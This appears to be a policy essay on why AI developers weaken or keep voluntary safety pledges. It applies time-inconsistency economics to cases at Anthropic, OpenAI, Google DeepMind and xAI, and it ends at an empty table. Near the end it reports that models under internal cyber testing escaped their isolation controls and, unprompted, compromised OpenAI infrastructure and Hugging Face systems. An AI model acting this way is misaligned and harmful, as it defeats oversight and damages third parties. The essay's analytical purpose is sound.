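In their two-period version, the government chooses policies π₁ and π₂, and the public makes decisions x₁ and x₂. The public's first decision depends partly on the policy it expects in the second period. A policy is consistent if the government makes the best choice available in each period, given what people have already done and assuming it will choose later policies the same way.

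By the second period, x₁ is fixed. A government choosing π₂ at that point therefore ignores how people's expectations of π₂ influenced x₁. The best plan for both periods takes that influence into account. If S measures how well the government achieves its goal, the condition for the best π₂ contains an extra term:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ × ∂x₂/∂x₁).

The first factor is the effect of the expected policy on people's earlier decisions, and the second is the value of that effect to society. The consistent policy is also the best one only if the product of these two factors is zero.

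One of Kydland and Prescott's examples is a flood plain where it would be better if nobody built. If the government could convince people that it would never build flood defences, they would live elsewhere. But people know that once the houses exist, the government will want to protect them, so they build. Patents raise the same problem. The promise of a patent encourages research, but once the invention exists, society would gain by letting everyone use it freely.

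Kydland and Prescott's main example concerns inflation. They assume that unemployment is u = λ(xᵉ − x) + u*, where x is inflation, xᵉ is the inflation people expect, λ is a positive constant and u* is the natural unemployment rate. Once expectations are fixed, the government can reduce unemployment by creating more inflation than people expected. People anticipate this, so inflation is high and unemployment is still u*. A government that had to keep prices stable would have the same unemployment without the inflation.

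This comparison suits safety pledges better than Coase's in some respects. An engineer deciding whether to join a developer, or a legislator deciding whether to wait, resembles the family choosing where to build. Each takes a hard-to-reverse step based on what they expect someone else to do later. The comparison also allows for good intentions. Kydland and Prescott say that their case against discretion does not assume policymakers are "stupid or evil". Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that they found the problem even in a society of identical households, where nobody's interests conflict.

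A public-spirited developer can be in the same position. When a pause is due, it may honestly conclude that pausing alone would achieve little because its rivals are already far ahead. But if those rivals had earlier expected it to pause, they might have slowed down too. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that commitment devices improve welfare in some circumstances. Their reasoning, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, is that if one company can convincingly commit to a slower and safer approach, its competitors should slow down in response.

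The result is less definite in Gan's model. When the labs start out level, slight restraint by one leads the others to slow down only if the commercial prize is large enough relative to what each lab would be worth without it. If the prize is smaller, they speed up.

The government in Kydland and Prescott's model tries to do what is best for society, while a company also has its own profits to consider. Their theory explains why good intentions may not be enough to keep a promise, but it does not address the problem of harm to outsiders.

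Kydland and Prescott's argument also bears on how easily a developer should be able to revise its policy. The economist Stanley Fischer recalled in 1988 that, until their paper appeared, the case for fixed monetary rules had looked weak because a central bank with discretion could adopt any policy a rule might require. Karnofsky's case for flexibility in safety frameworks has a similar appeal. Kydland and Prescott argued that a rule can be valuable because it shapes what people expect beforehand. They recommended simple rules, so that any departure would be obvious, and slow procedures for changing them except in emergencies. For example, they suggested a two-year delay before new monetary and fiscal rules took effect.

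### When new information justifies a change

The exception for emergencies matters more for an AI developer than for Coase's monopolist. The monopolist knows her costs and market from the start, whereas a developer may later learn that it chose the wrong threshold or safeguard.

A developer may even find that it cannot keep all its promises. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines two common proposals for slowing AI development, a limit on the monthly risk of catastrophe and a limit on delay. A developer can meet both only if safety research provides enough protection, and nobody has measured how much it provides. In Gan's scenario, the final model without protection would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows. Safety research would have to halve the danger 5.8 times, which would take at least 17.2 months even with all of the lab's computing power. The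 deadline allows 30 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, it would take longer than that, and even a sincere developer could not satisfy both limits.

A promise can allow for some of this uncertainty in advance. Kydland and Prescott note that their argument still holds if decisions depend on later observations, as they do under an if-then commitment. But outsiders must be able to check whether the condition has been met. According to Gallagher, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he did not think this had led the company to make unreasonable judgements.

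A general right to revise a safety policy lets a developer respond to surprises that no condition anticipated. Anthropic always had that right, as Karnofsky pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), although he acknowledged that many people had taken the policy to be binding. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company revising its policy has learned something or is making an excuse. If they expect excuses, they will trust the promise less from the start, so even an honest developer will gain less by making it.

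### Time inconsistency, racing and insincerity

Companies may abandon a pledge for at least three reasons besides new information. The first is time inconsistency, where a company would gladly have bound itself at first but no longer wants to comply. The second is a race, where a company may reject restraint from the start unless its rivals are bound too. In Gan's model, labs choose their speed only once, yet each would still break a voluntary agreement to slow down. The third is insincerity. An insincere company never intends to comply and makes the pledge only for the early benefit.

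The remedy depends on why a company might break its pledge. If the reason is time inconsistency, a device that binds that company alone can solve the problem. In a race, such a device may achieve only a fraction of what a rule that binds every competitor would (27% in Gan's main scenario). If the company is insincere, it will try to avoid any device that would constrain it.

A company's response to an offer to bind it is therefore useful evidence of whether it intends to keep its promise. In the invented example, a developer that people already trust can earn 6.5 by breaking its promise but only 4 by binding itself, so an insincere one would refuse. A sincere one has less reason to refuse. The test works poorly for a company that nobody trusts, because even an insincere one would rather bind itself and earn 4 than refuse and get −1.5.

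Behaviour that changes with what rivals do would be evidence of a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants based their choices on their opponent's earlier actions and were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind. Companies may behave differently, but their records could show the same pattern. If a company refused to act alone but supported a rule that binds everyone, that would also point to a race.

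Companies can show restraint even when they compete. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. When the risk of disaster is low, they race. At intermediate risk, they may either race or hold back. At high risk, holding back is still an equilibrium, but racing throughout is not. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they release them. If a race explains broken pledges, companies should show more restraint when they see greater danger and can observe their rivals' progress.

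One can detect insincerity by looking at what a company did while its promise was still easy to keep. A developer that intended to comply would probably have started work on the safeguards early. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on their public conduct and gave 11 of them zero for protecting model weights. This looks more like inaction from the start than a retreat under pressure, although some of those companies may have had protections they did not disclose.

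Judgements made after a developer retreats from a pledge are weaker evidence than predictions made beforehand. After Anthropic revised its policy, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI developers, said he had been right to call it empty. In a discussion of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a reader asked where he had said so before the revision. Even an accurate prediction could have been based on expected competitive pressure instead of bad faith. In July 2024, according to Gallagher, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard policies of this kind once the policies became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate commitments that reduced returns.

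Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, suggested the cause was a race when he told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". A company might give that reason whatever its real motive, but others have retreated too. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, July 2026) reported that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned their pause commitments. Four similar retreats make shared pressures a more likely explanation than one company's bad faith. They do not show whether the cause was a race or time inconsistency, because all four companies faced strong rivals while their promises were becoming harder to keep.

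## How safety pledges are weakened, and how often they are kept

AI companies back away from a safety pledge by changing its wording, making it depend on what rivals do, deciding that it does not cover the model in question, putting off defining it, or letting its deadline pass. They seldom announce that they will break it. Each of these methods makes retreat easier, because a pledge that requires less is easier to keep, and a company's reputation suffers less when outsiders cannot tell whether it has broken its word.

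### Rewriting the text

In 2025 Google DeepMind replaced version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework with version 3.0. Stelling, Murray and colleagues compared the two versions in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025, revised 2026) and found that several passages had become less definite.

| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Progress well above 2020–2024 rates, for example twice as fast | Progress well above "historical rates" |
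| Safety case (the argument that a model's risk is acceptable) | DeepMind "will" update it after new tests and threat models | DeepMind "may" update it if it thinks this necessary |
| Oversight | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Rivals' models | No provision | DeepMind may consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models |

An outsider could at least try to check whether AI research was moving twice as fast as in 2020–2024, but the phrase "historical rates" lets DeepMind choose the comparison period. However, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) credits DeepMind with extending its framework to manipulation, misaligned models and models used only inside the company.

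DeepMind gave no clear reasons for weakening the passages, so outsiders cannot tell whether it did so because of something it had learned or because it wanted fewer constraints. Its internal practice may not have changed. Stelling and colleagues contrast DeepMind with Anthropic, which explained at length why it dropped its pause commitment in February 2026.

They also found weaker wording at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In a draft framework of February 2025, xAI promised to have outside experts test its safeguards and to notify law enforcement "immediately" of an imminent threat. In the August version, xAI dropped the promise of outside testing and the draft's specific capability thresholds, and wrote that it "may" notify law enforcement. In July, between the two versions, it had released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded the draft thresholds. It is unclear whether those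 thresholds ever applied to Grok 4, because xAI (2025) had written in the draft that it expected to apply the policy only to future models "not currently in development".

Companies have rewritten their rules for customers in the same way. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all banned military uses of their models, then gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

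### Making safeguards depend on rivals

OpenAI added its competitor clause in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected in particular to a sentence in which the company said "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That sentence comes from OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), and the clause in the framework itself is narrower. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that overall risk does not rise meaningfully and stay more protective than the rival. It would also have to confirm rigorously what the rival had done and share information to support its claim to be more protective. It could relax its requirements only in the capability area concerned.

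There is a reasonable case for such a clause. OpenAI can already rewrite its framework whenever it likes, so the clause arguably adds conditions to that freedom. OpenAI's safeguards also prevent less harm if an equally dangerous model is already available without protection. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if competitors proceed with weaker safeguards.

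But a developer that uses a competitor clause is still complying with its framework, so its reputation will probably suffer less than if it had broken a promise. The condition about overall risk also becomes easier to meet as other companies become more careless, because one more poorly protected model adds little risk once another is in circulation. The duty to keep stronger safeguards than the rival prevents OpenAI from having the weakest at the frontier, but the least careful company can still determine how far OpenAI may lower its own.

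OpenAI can also take its rivals into account without using the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models, among other factors. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to make an announcement or stay ahead of the rival at that step.

Other developers have set thresholds that depend on their rivals' models. Stelling and colleagues report that Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic scenario. Read literally, the threshold would apply to neither model if two companies reached the same dangerous ability at the same time. If one company lowers its standards, it also lowers the baseline for all the others that measure themselves against it.

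### Narrowing what a pledge covers

A company can narrow a pledge before it has to act on it, or afterward. OpenAI did so beforehand in April 2025, when it removed persuasion, such as the use of models for political manipulation, from its Preparedness Framework. It said persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. People may disagree with the decision, but they had advance notice of it.

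xAI narrowed a pledge after a model had failed to meet it. In its framework of 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) set a limit that left little room for interpretation: it would accept the risk of deploying a system only if the system's dishonesty rate was "less than 1 out of 2" on a test called MASK. The test compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model holds a consistent belief and then contradicts it.

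Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) gave a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new coding model. xAI wrote that this did not pose serious concerns because the company did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. The framework made no exception for coding models. xAI also wrote in the same card that it had run most of its usual safety tests because customers could use the model for general chat.

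Drew reported the violation in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* after the watchdog AI Lab Watch pointed it out. Gallagher of the Midas Project, which tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, adds that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with a coding agent, because it acts on its user's behalf instead of only answering questions.

xAI did not then write an exception into its policy. In December 2025 xAI (2025) repeated the limit word for word. By the end of June 2026 it had disappeared, together with a rule that models must answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry. xAI (2026) now promises to proceed only if it determines that the risks are "acceptable", which is much harder for an outsider to dispute than a percentage.

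The breach may not have made anyone much less safe. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models. The case is still damaging evidence about credibility, because the pledge was new and precise, and xAI could probably have kept it just by holding back one coding model. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49% according to Gallagher, so the limit was achievable.

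Two other disputes are less clear-cut. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model at the High level for cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard for safeguards against misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI argued that the wording was ambiguous and that these safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work alone for long periods, an ability OpenAI has no robust way to measure.

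The framework partly supports OpenAI, because its description of the risk from models at this level mentions the danger of combining cyber skills with long-range autonomy. But its list of requirements for the same level includes safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use and does not mention autonomy, so the critics' reading is more natural. No outside body had the power to settle the question before the release.

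Google's dispute with the Midas Project concerned what counts as a new model. Google's framework calls for testing when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 the company updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the existing tests applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, then said Google had run additional tests. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on that model all along. If Google did run the extra tests, it may well have kept its promise, but nobody outside the company could check this during that week.

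### Leaving the highest level undefined

In April 2025 OpenAI left the safeguards for Critical models undefined in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Its default in all three was to halt development.

Halting by default is stricter than what many companies have promised, but it is weaker if the company sets the safety standard only when a nearly finished model is waiting. By then the company knows how burdensome the standard will be, which it would not have known exactly years earlier, and it can end the halt by choosing a standard that it already meets. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Doing so would reduce the temptation to choose such a standard.

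An undefined safeguard is worse if the threshold is also slow to trigger. One sign of Critical self-improvement in OpenAI's framework is a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, four weeks), sustained for several months. By the time OpenAI could confirm that, it would have built three or more additional generations. The framework also lists an earlier sign, an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists, and the pledge's value depends largely on whether OpenAI acts on that sign.

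Other companies have left similar gaps, especially for the danger that people lose control of an AI system. Stelling and colleagues gave the frameworks' measures against this danger a median score of 6%. Companies tend to describe research they intend to do. Anthropic, for instance, promised in the version they examined to develop "an affirmative case" that such a model would be safe, without explaining how it would do so. This may be honest, since nobody yet knows which measures would work, but it leaves outsiders with almost nothing to hold the company to.

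### Missed deadlines and lapsed promises

In its draft safety policy of February 2025, xAI wrote that it planned to release an updated version "within three months", but the update took more than six. Such a delay does a company little harm in itself, but xAI released Grok 4 during the delay.

Some signatories of the Seoul commitments have missed their deadline by much longer. Stelling and colleagues, who covered eighteen of the twenty signatories, name six that had not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. In its July 2026 index, about seventeen months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) to publish one.

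A promise of resources can lapse with even less notice. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team for superalignment, the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the team's work over four years. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to the promised share.

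The wording of OpenAI's promise made it hard to enforce, even in public debate. OpenAI did not publish how much computing power it had secured, so outsiders could not work out what 20% came to. It also set no yearly minimum, so a shortfall in the first year did not yet break the promise. The four years would not end until July 2027, when the team meant to use the computing power would have been gone for three years.

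### How much companies can show they have done

Individual cases show how pledges fail but not how often. The most systematic attempt to measure compliance is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, in which Jennifer Wang and her co-authors turned the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions, based on the commitments' wording, and answered them for each of the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. The questions included whether a company had outsiders test its models and whether it had a programme to detect insider threats. The researchers used only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports.

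OpenAI scored highest at 83%, Apple scored lowest at 13%, and the average was 53%. For six of the eight commitments, at least one company earned full marks. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, averaging 17%, or 8 of 48 possible points (three questions for each of 16 companies).

A zero means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence, so the company may still have done something. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail, and only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything. Some of the companies with a zero for weight security also develop few models of their own. Apple signed a year after OpenAI and had only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence. A high score may overstate what a company did, because it relies on the company's own account. The six companies with the highest scores were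 the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. They may be more diligent than the rest or just better at documenting what they do.

The scoring also treats easy and difficult promises alike. Seven of the 30 questions concern public reporting and only three concern weight security, so a company that left its weights unprotected could still score 90%. Other questions cover whether a company "advances AI safety research" or supports education about AI, which several signatories would have done without any pledge. Wang and colleagues recognise this and recommend that companies report what they changed because of a commitment. None of the eight commitments requires a company to hold back a dangerous model, so OpenAI's 83% is little evidence of whether it would.

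### How much the frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues graded the promises in twelve companies' safety frameworks but did not assess whether the companies had kept them. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. One researcher scored each framework on each criterion from 0 to 100%, and others reviewed the scores. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%.

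The researchers also calculated what a company would score if, for each criterion, it adopted the best provision from any of the twelve.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

A company with the median score could triple it without inventing anything. The gap is widest in governance, where AI companies could copy the risk committees and internal auditors that banks and nuclear operators have long had. Seven of the twelve frameworks do not mention internal audit. Even the combined score is low in risk analysis, perhaps because nobody has worked out good methods for frontier AI.

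The 54% figure is not evidence that a leading developer could easily keep to that level, because the best provision for 16 of the 65 criteria came from outside the five leading developers. NVIDIA, for example, promises regular safety drills. As Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, ambitious promises are easier to publish for a company that faces less pressure to carry them out. A company far from developing any dangerous capability can promise a great deal that it is very unlikely to have to carry out.

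The grades also depend on judgement. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, and reasonable graders could disagree about whether a vague passage is worth 25% or 50%. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that finished third, although the researchers disclose this and publish their reasoning for every score. They give credit for having a threshold even if it is too high to catch a dangerous model. They gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which considers a broader range of conduct, gave Meta 5% and DeepMind 20%.

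A good safety framework is no evidence that the company follows it. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card even though it had promised to share test results. This study gave full credit for written commitments whether or not the company kept them.

### What expert reviewers concluded

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index covers both what companies promise and what they do. The institute collected material on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, arranged it under 37 indicators, and asked seven outside experts to grade the companies in six areas. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers' criticism of xAI fits the case of Grok Code Fast 1. They found no procedure linking a breached threshold to the decision to release a model, which made xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding".

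Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally as a model approached a danger limit. Some of them cited what competitors might do. One reviewer called this a "moving goalpost".

It is unclear how far the grades can be trusted. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute publishes only average grades, so readers cannot see how much the panel disagreed. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral objected that the approach penalises companies that release their model weights openly and leave safety controls to their customers. Four of the nine companies, including Mistral and xAI, did not answer the institute's survey.

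These objections weaken the finding about pause pledges less, because it rests mainly on published documents, whose old and new versions anyone can compare, and because all four companies concerned answered the survey. Deciding how serious each change was still takes judgement. A company that deletes a promise and one that adds conditions to it both count as having weakened or voided it, though the second may still pause in some circumstances. The finding also concerns what the companies had promised by June 2026, which is little evidence of what they would do when a model became dangerous.

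### Pledges that were expensive to keep

None of these projects calculates the share of pledges that companies kept when they fell due, and such a figure could mislead. Suppose a company makes twenty promises, eighteen of which require almost no sacrifice. It keeps those eighteen, breaks one of the other two, and rewrites the last one before it falls due. It has then kept 18 of the 19 promises that fell due, or 95%, even though it kept neither of the two that required a significant sacrifice.

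The companies' known breaches are also a biased sample. Outsiders could establish that xAI had exceeded its limit only because xAI had set a numerical limit and published its result. A company that sets no numerical limit, or doesn't publish its results, has a cleaner public record. Watchdogs also have more reason to write about a broken promise than a kept one.

Companies have kept many of the easier pledges. Twelve published safety frameworks after the Seoul summit, and Anthropic delivered the sabotage risk report it had promised. This is some evidence of reliability, since the cases of Mistral and Zhipu show that companies can fail even to publish a document. But it is weak evidence of what a company would do if keeping its word meant giving up revenue or falling behind a rival.

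The useful evidence on whether developers keep safety pledges comes from the few occasions when restraint required a sacrifice. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the development of Astra, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model. But xAI released a model that exceeded the company's own limit, OpenAI failed to give its superalignment team the computing power it had promised, and four developers weakened their pledges to pause. These cases are too few and too different to yield a rate, but they show that companies sometimes keep a pledge that requires a sacrifice, and that publishing a pledge is not enough to make them keep it.

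## The promises to pause at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to stop developing a model if they could not make it safe enough. Anthropic withdrew its promise in February 2026, before any model had required a pause. In August 2026, a model put OpenAI's promise to the test, and the company held back some of its work for several weeks before releasing the model. These are the best-documented tests of a pause commitment so far. The outcomes probably differed partly because OpenAI could see how its pause would end.

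### Anthropic's commitment and its exceptions

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic assigned each model to an AI Safety Level (ASL), and each level had its own safeguards. ASL-2 applied to the models of the time, and ASL-3 to models that could, for example, give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever it could build more powerful models before it could meet the safeguards for their level. It expected the rule to speed up its safety work, since it would have to finish that work to end a pause.

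The policy had a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency". Anthropic's example was a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it. Anthropic could then loosen its own restrictions if AI would help in the defence, but only after consulting governments. An ordinary competitor with poor safeguards did not qualify.

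Version 2.0, in October 2024, widened this exception into a competitor clause, six months before OpenAI adopted one. The exception no longer required the rival to be a rogue state or Anthropic to consult a government first. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this put the world at serious risk. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little to the existing danger. If it did lower its safeguards, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate.

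Anthropic lists eight versions of the policy up to May 2026.

| Version | In force from | Main effect on the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Pause if safeguards are not ready, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Pause remains, with a broader exception for rivals' conduct |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New thresholds for AI research and for help to state weapons programmes |
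| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Fewer kinds of insider threat covered by ASL-3 security |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Pause commitment dropped |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Anthropic "free to" pause if it sees fit |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | More power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust over outside reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |

Some smaller changes also made the policy easier to satisfy. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before it trained a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards. Version 2.1 replaced that promise with a general commitment to re-evaluate the thresholds whenever the company upgraded its safeguards. In February 2026, nine months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic still described its higher levels as "largely undefined".

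Version 3.1 settled an ambiguity about AI that speeds up AI research. Readers had pointed out that "doubling the rate of progress" could refer to the productivity of researchers or to the overall growth of AI capabilities. Anthropic chose the second reading and described the change as a clarification. That reading is probably less demanding for the company, because research also depends on computing power, so researchers could become twice as productive well before capabilities grew twice as fast.

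### The safeguards Anthropic did put in place

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic was not certain that the model had passed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but could no longer rule it out. To comply with the standard, it developed more accurate classifiers, separate AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. It found the whole standard feasible to implement at a reasonable cost.

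This tested the policy, though less severely than a pause would have. The company spent money and engineering time on a requirement that it could have avoided by giving itself the benefit of the doubt. But the safeguards were ready when the model was, so the company did not have to hold the model back to keep its promise.

Anthropic had also adjusted the ASL-3 security standard eight days before activating it. Until then, the only insiders explicitly outside its scope were highly sophisticated, state-compromised ones. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called the revision minor. Outsiders cannot tell how much work it saved, and it may simply have corrected a standard that was too ambitious for its level. Still, time inconsistency would predict this timing, since the company learned exactly how burdensome the requirement was just before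 it had to meet it.

### Why Anthropic dropped the commitment

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the next threshold for AI research, but said that this was becoming hard to conclude with confidence and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The announcement explains the rewrite in detail but never uses the word "pause", so readers unfamiliar with the earlier versions would not learn from it that the company had withdrawn its best-known promise.

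Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave three main reasons for it, and Anthropic gave similar reasons in its announcement. One was that some of the security goals were out of reach. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research institute, on protecting model weights. The report's highest security level, SL5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. RAND considered SL5 "currently not possible" and expected that reaching it would require help from national security agencies. A company that had promised to pause until it reached such a level could not end the pause on its own.

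Anthropic writes that it recognised from the start that one company alone would probably find some of the later safeguards difficult or impossible to put in place. It hoped that governments would see the danger and help by the time it needed those safeguards. That help did not come, because policy in Washington shifted towards competitiveness and growth. The company had therefore promised a pause that it knew it might be unable to end, and had relied on others to make the promise practical to keep.

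Karnofsky's second reason was that the old policy created pressure to judge models to be below a threshold. Anthropic's experience with biology shows how this could happen. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not establish that the risk was high either. The company supported an extensive trial in a physical laboratory, and the results were also ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. When the evidence is this unclear, people have to use their judgement, and they know that finding a model to be above the threshold would halt the company's main work.

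In terms of the keep-or-break condition, a developer can avoid the cost C by deciding that the promise does not yet apply. A larger penalty for breaking the promise leaves this option open and may make it more tempting. Karnofsky's argument is therefore a serious argument against attaching drastic consequences to a vague test. It is less convincing as a case for removing the consequences, because the company could instead have let someone without a stake in the answer decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Version 3.0 does provide for outside review in some circumstances, but that review covers the company's risk reports and does not trigger a pause.

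His third reason was that pausing alone would not send the public a clear signal. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and rivals to act as well. But the tests were ambiguous, and if the company was unsure whether its own model was dangerous, it could hardly expect others to stop work because of its findings. If they did not stop, its own pause would prevent little harm.

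Anthropic considered keeping the old structure and defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it could easily comply. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. That was the right decision, because a commitment to pause under such a loose standard would have misled anyone who relied on it. Anthropic could also have kept the promise to pause where it could build the missing safeguards itself, and dropped it only where they depended on a government. Karnofsky's first argument does not apply to safeguards that Anthropic could build itself.

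### Whether Anthropic broke its word

On a strict reading, Anthropic revised its promise rather than breaking it. Nobody has shown that it trained or released a model while its policy required a pause. It changed the policy openly and through its own procedure, and Karnofsky pointed out that it had always been free to do so.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, and Zvi Mowshowitz replied that people had relied on the promise. This objection applies whether or not the policy had an amendment clause. Someone who joined Anthropic because it would stop at a dangerous point relied on the word "commit", and got no warning that the company thought it might withdraw the commitment when it became hard to keep. Karnofsky acknowledged that many people had understood the policy as binding. A company that knows this and benefits from it has some responsibility to correct the impression before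 the promise becomes hard to keep.

Williams and Freund preferred the new policy's greater honesty but recognised the loss of trust. That greater honesty came only in February 2026, after people had acted for two and a half years on the impression the old policy gave.

Anthropic announced version 3.0 on 24 February and put it into force the same day, whereas Kydland and Prescott suggested a two-year delay for new economic rules. Even three months would have given Anthropic's employees and others outside its leadership time to object while the old promise still held. A delay would also have made the company's explanation easier to believe, because a revision that takes effect later is less useful for getting past an immediate obstacle.

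Anthropic replaced the commitment with regular risk reports and public goals. The reports must explain any gap between its actual safeguards and those it recommends for the whole industry. By April 2026, Anthropic had reported meeting two of the goals, which were to launch several ambitious research projects on security and to complete an internal report on data retention. Goals like these are useful and easy to verify, but they would not stop a dangerous model. The statement in version 3.1 that Anthropic remains free to pause adds nothing, since any company may do so. The current policy still mentions delay, but ties it partly to the company's position relative to its rivals.

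### What OpenAI had to do at the Critical level

OpenAI's April 2025 framework called for a halt at the Critical level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI also required additional safeguards during development for models it forecast would reach that level.

OpenAI's rule was easier to satisfy than Anthropic's old one because OpenAI could choose a standard it could meet. Its framework did not require security that RAND thought impossible before a halt could end.

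### The pause in the summer of 2026

The events began with a security failure. OpenAI was running internal tests of its models' cyber abilities with some safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face. Astra was not one of the models involved.

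OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then reviewed these workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume.

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. The next day it announced this and the partial pause, and extended its monitoring to all internal use of Astra with tools. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration it planned to delay the release.

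| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
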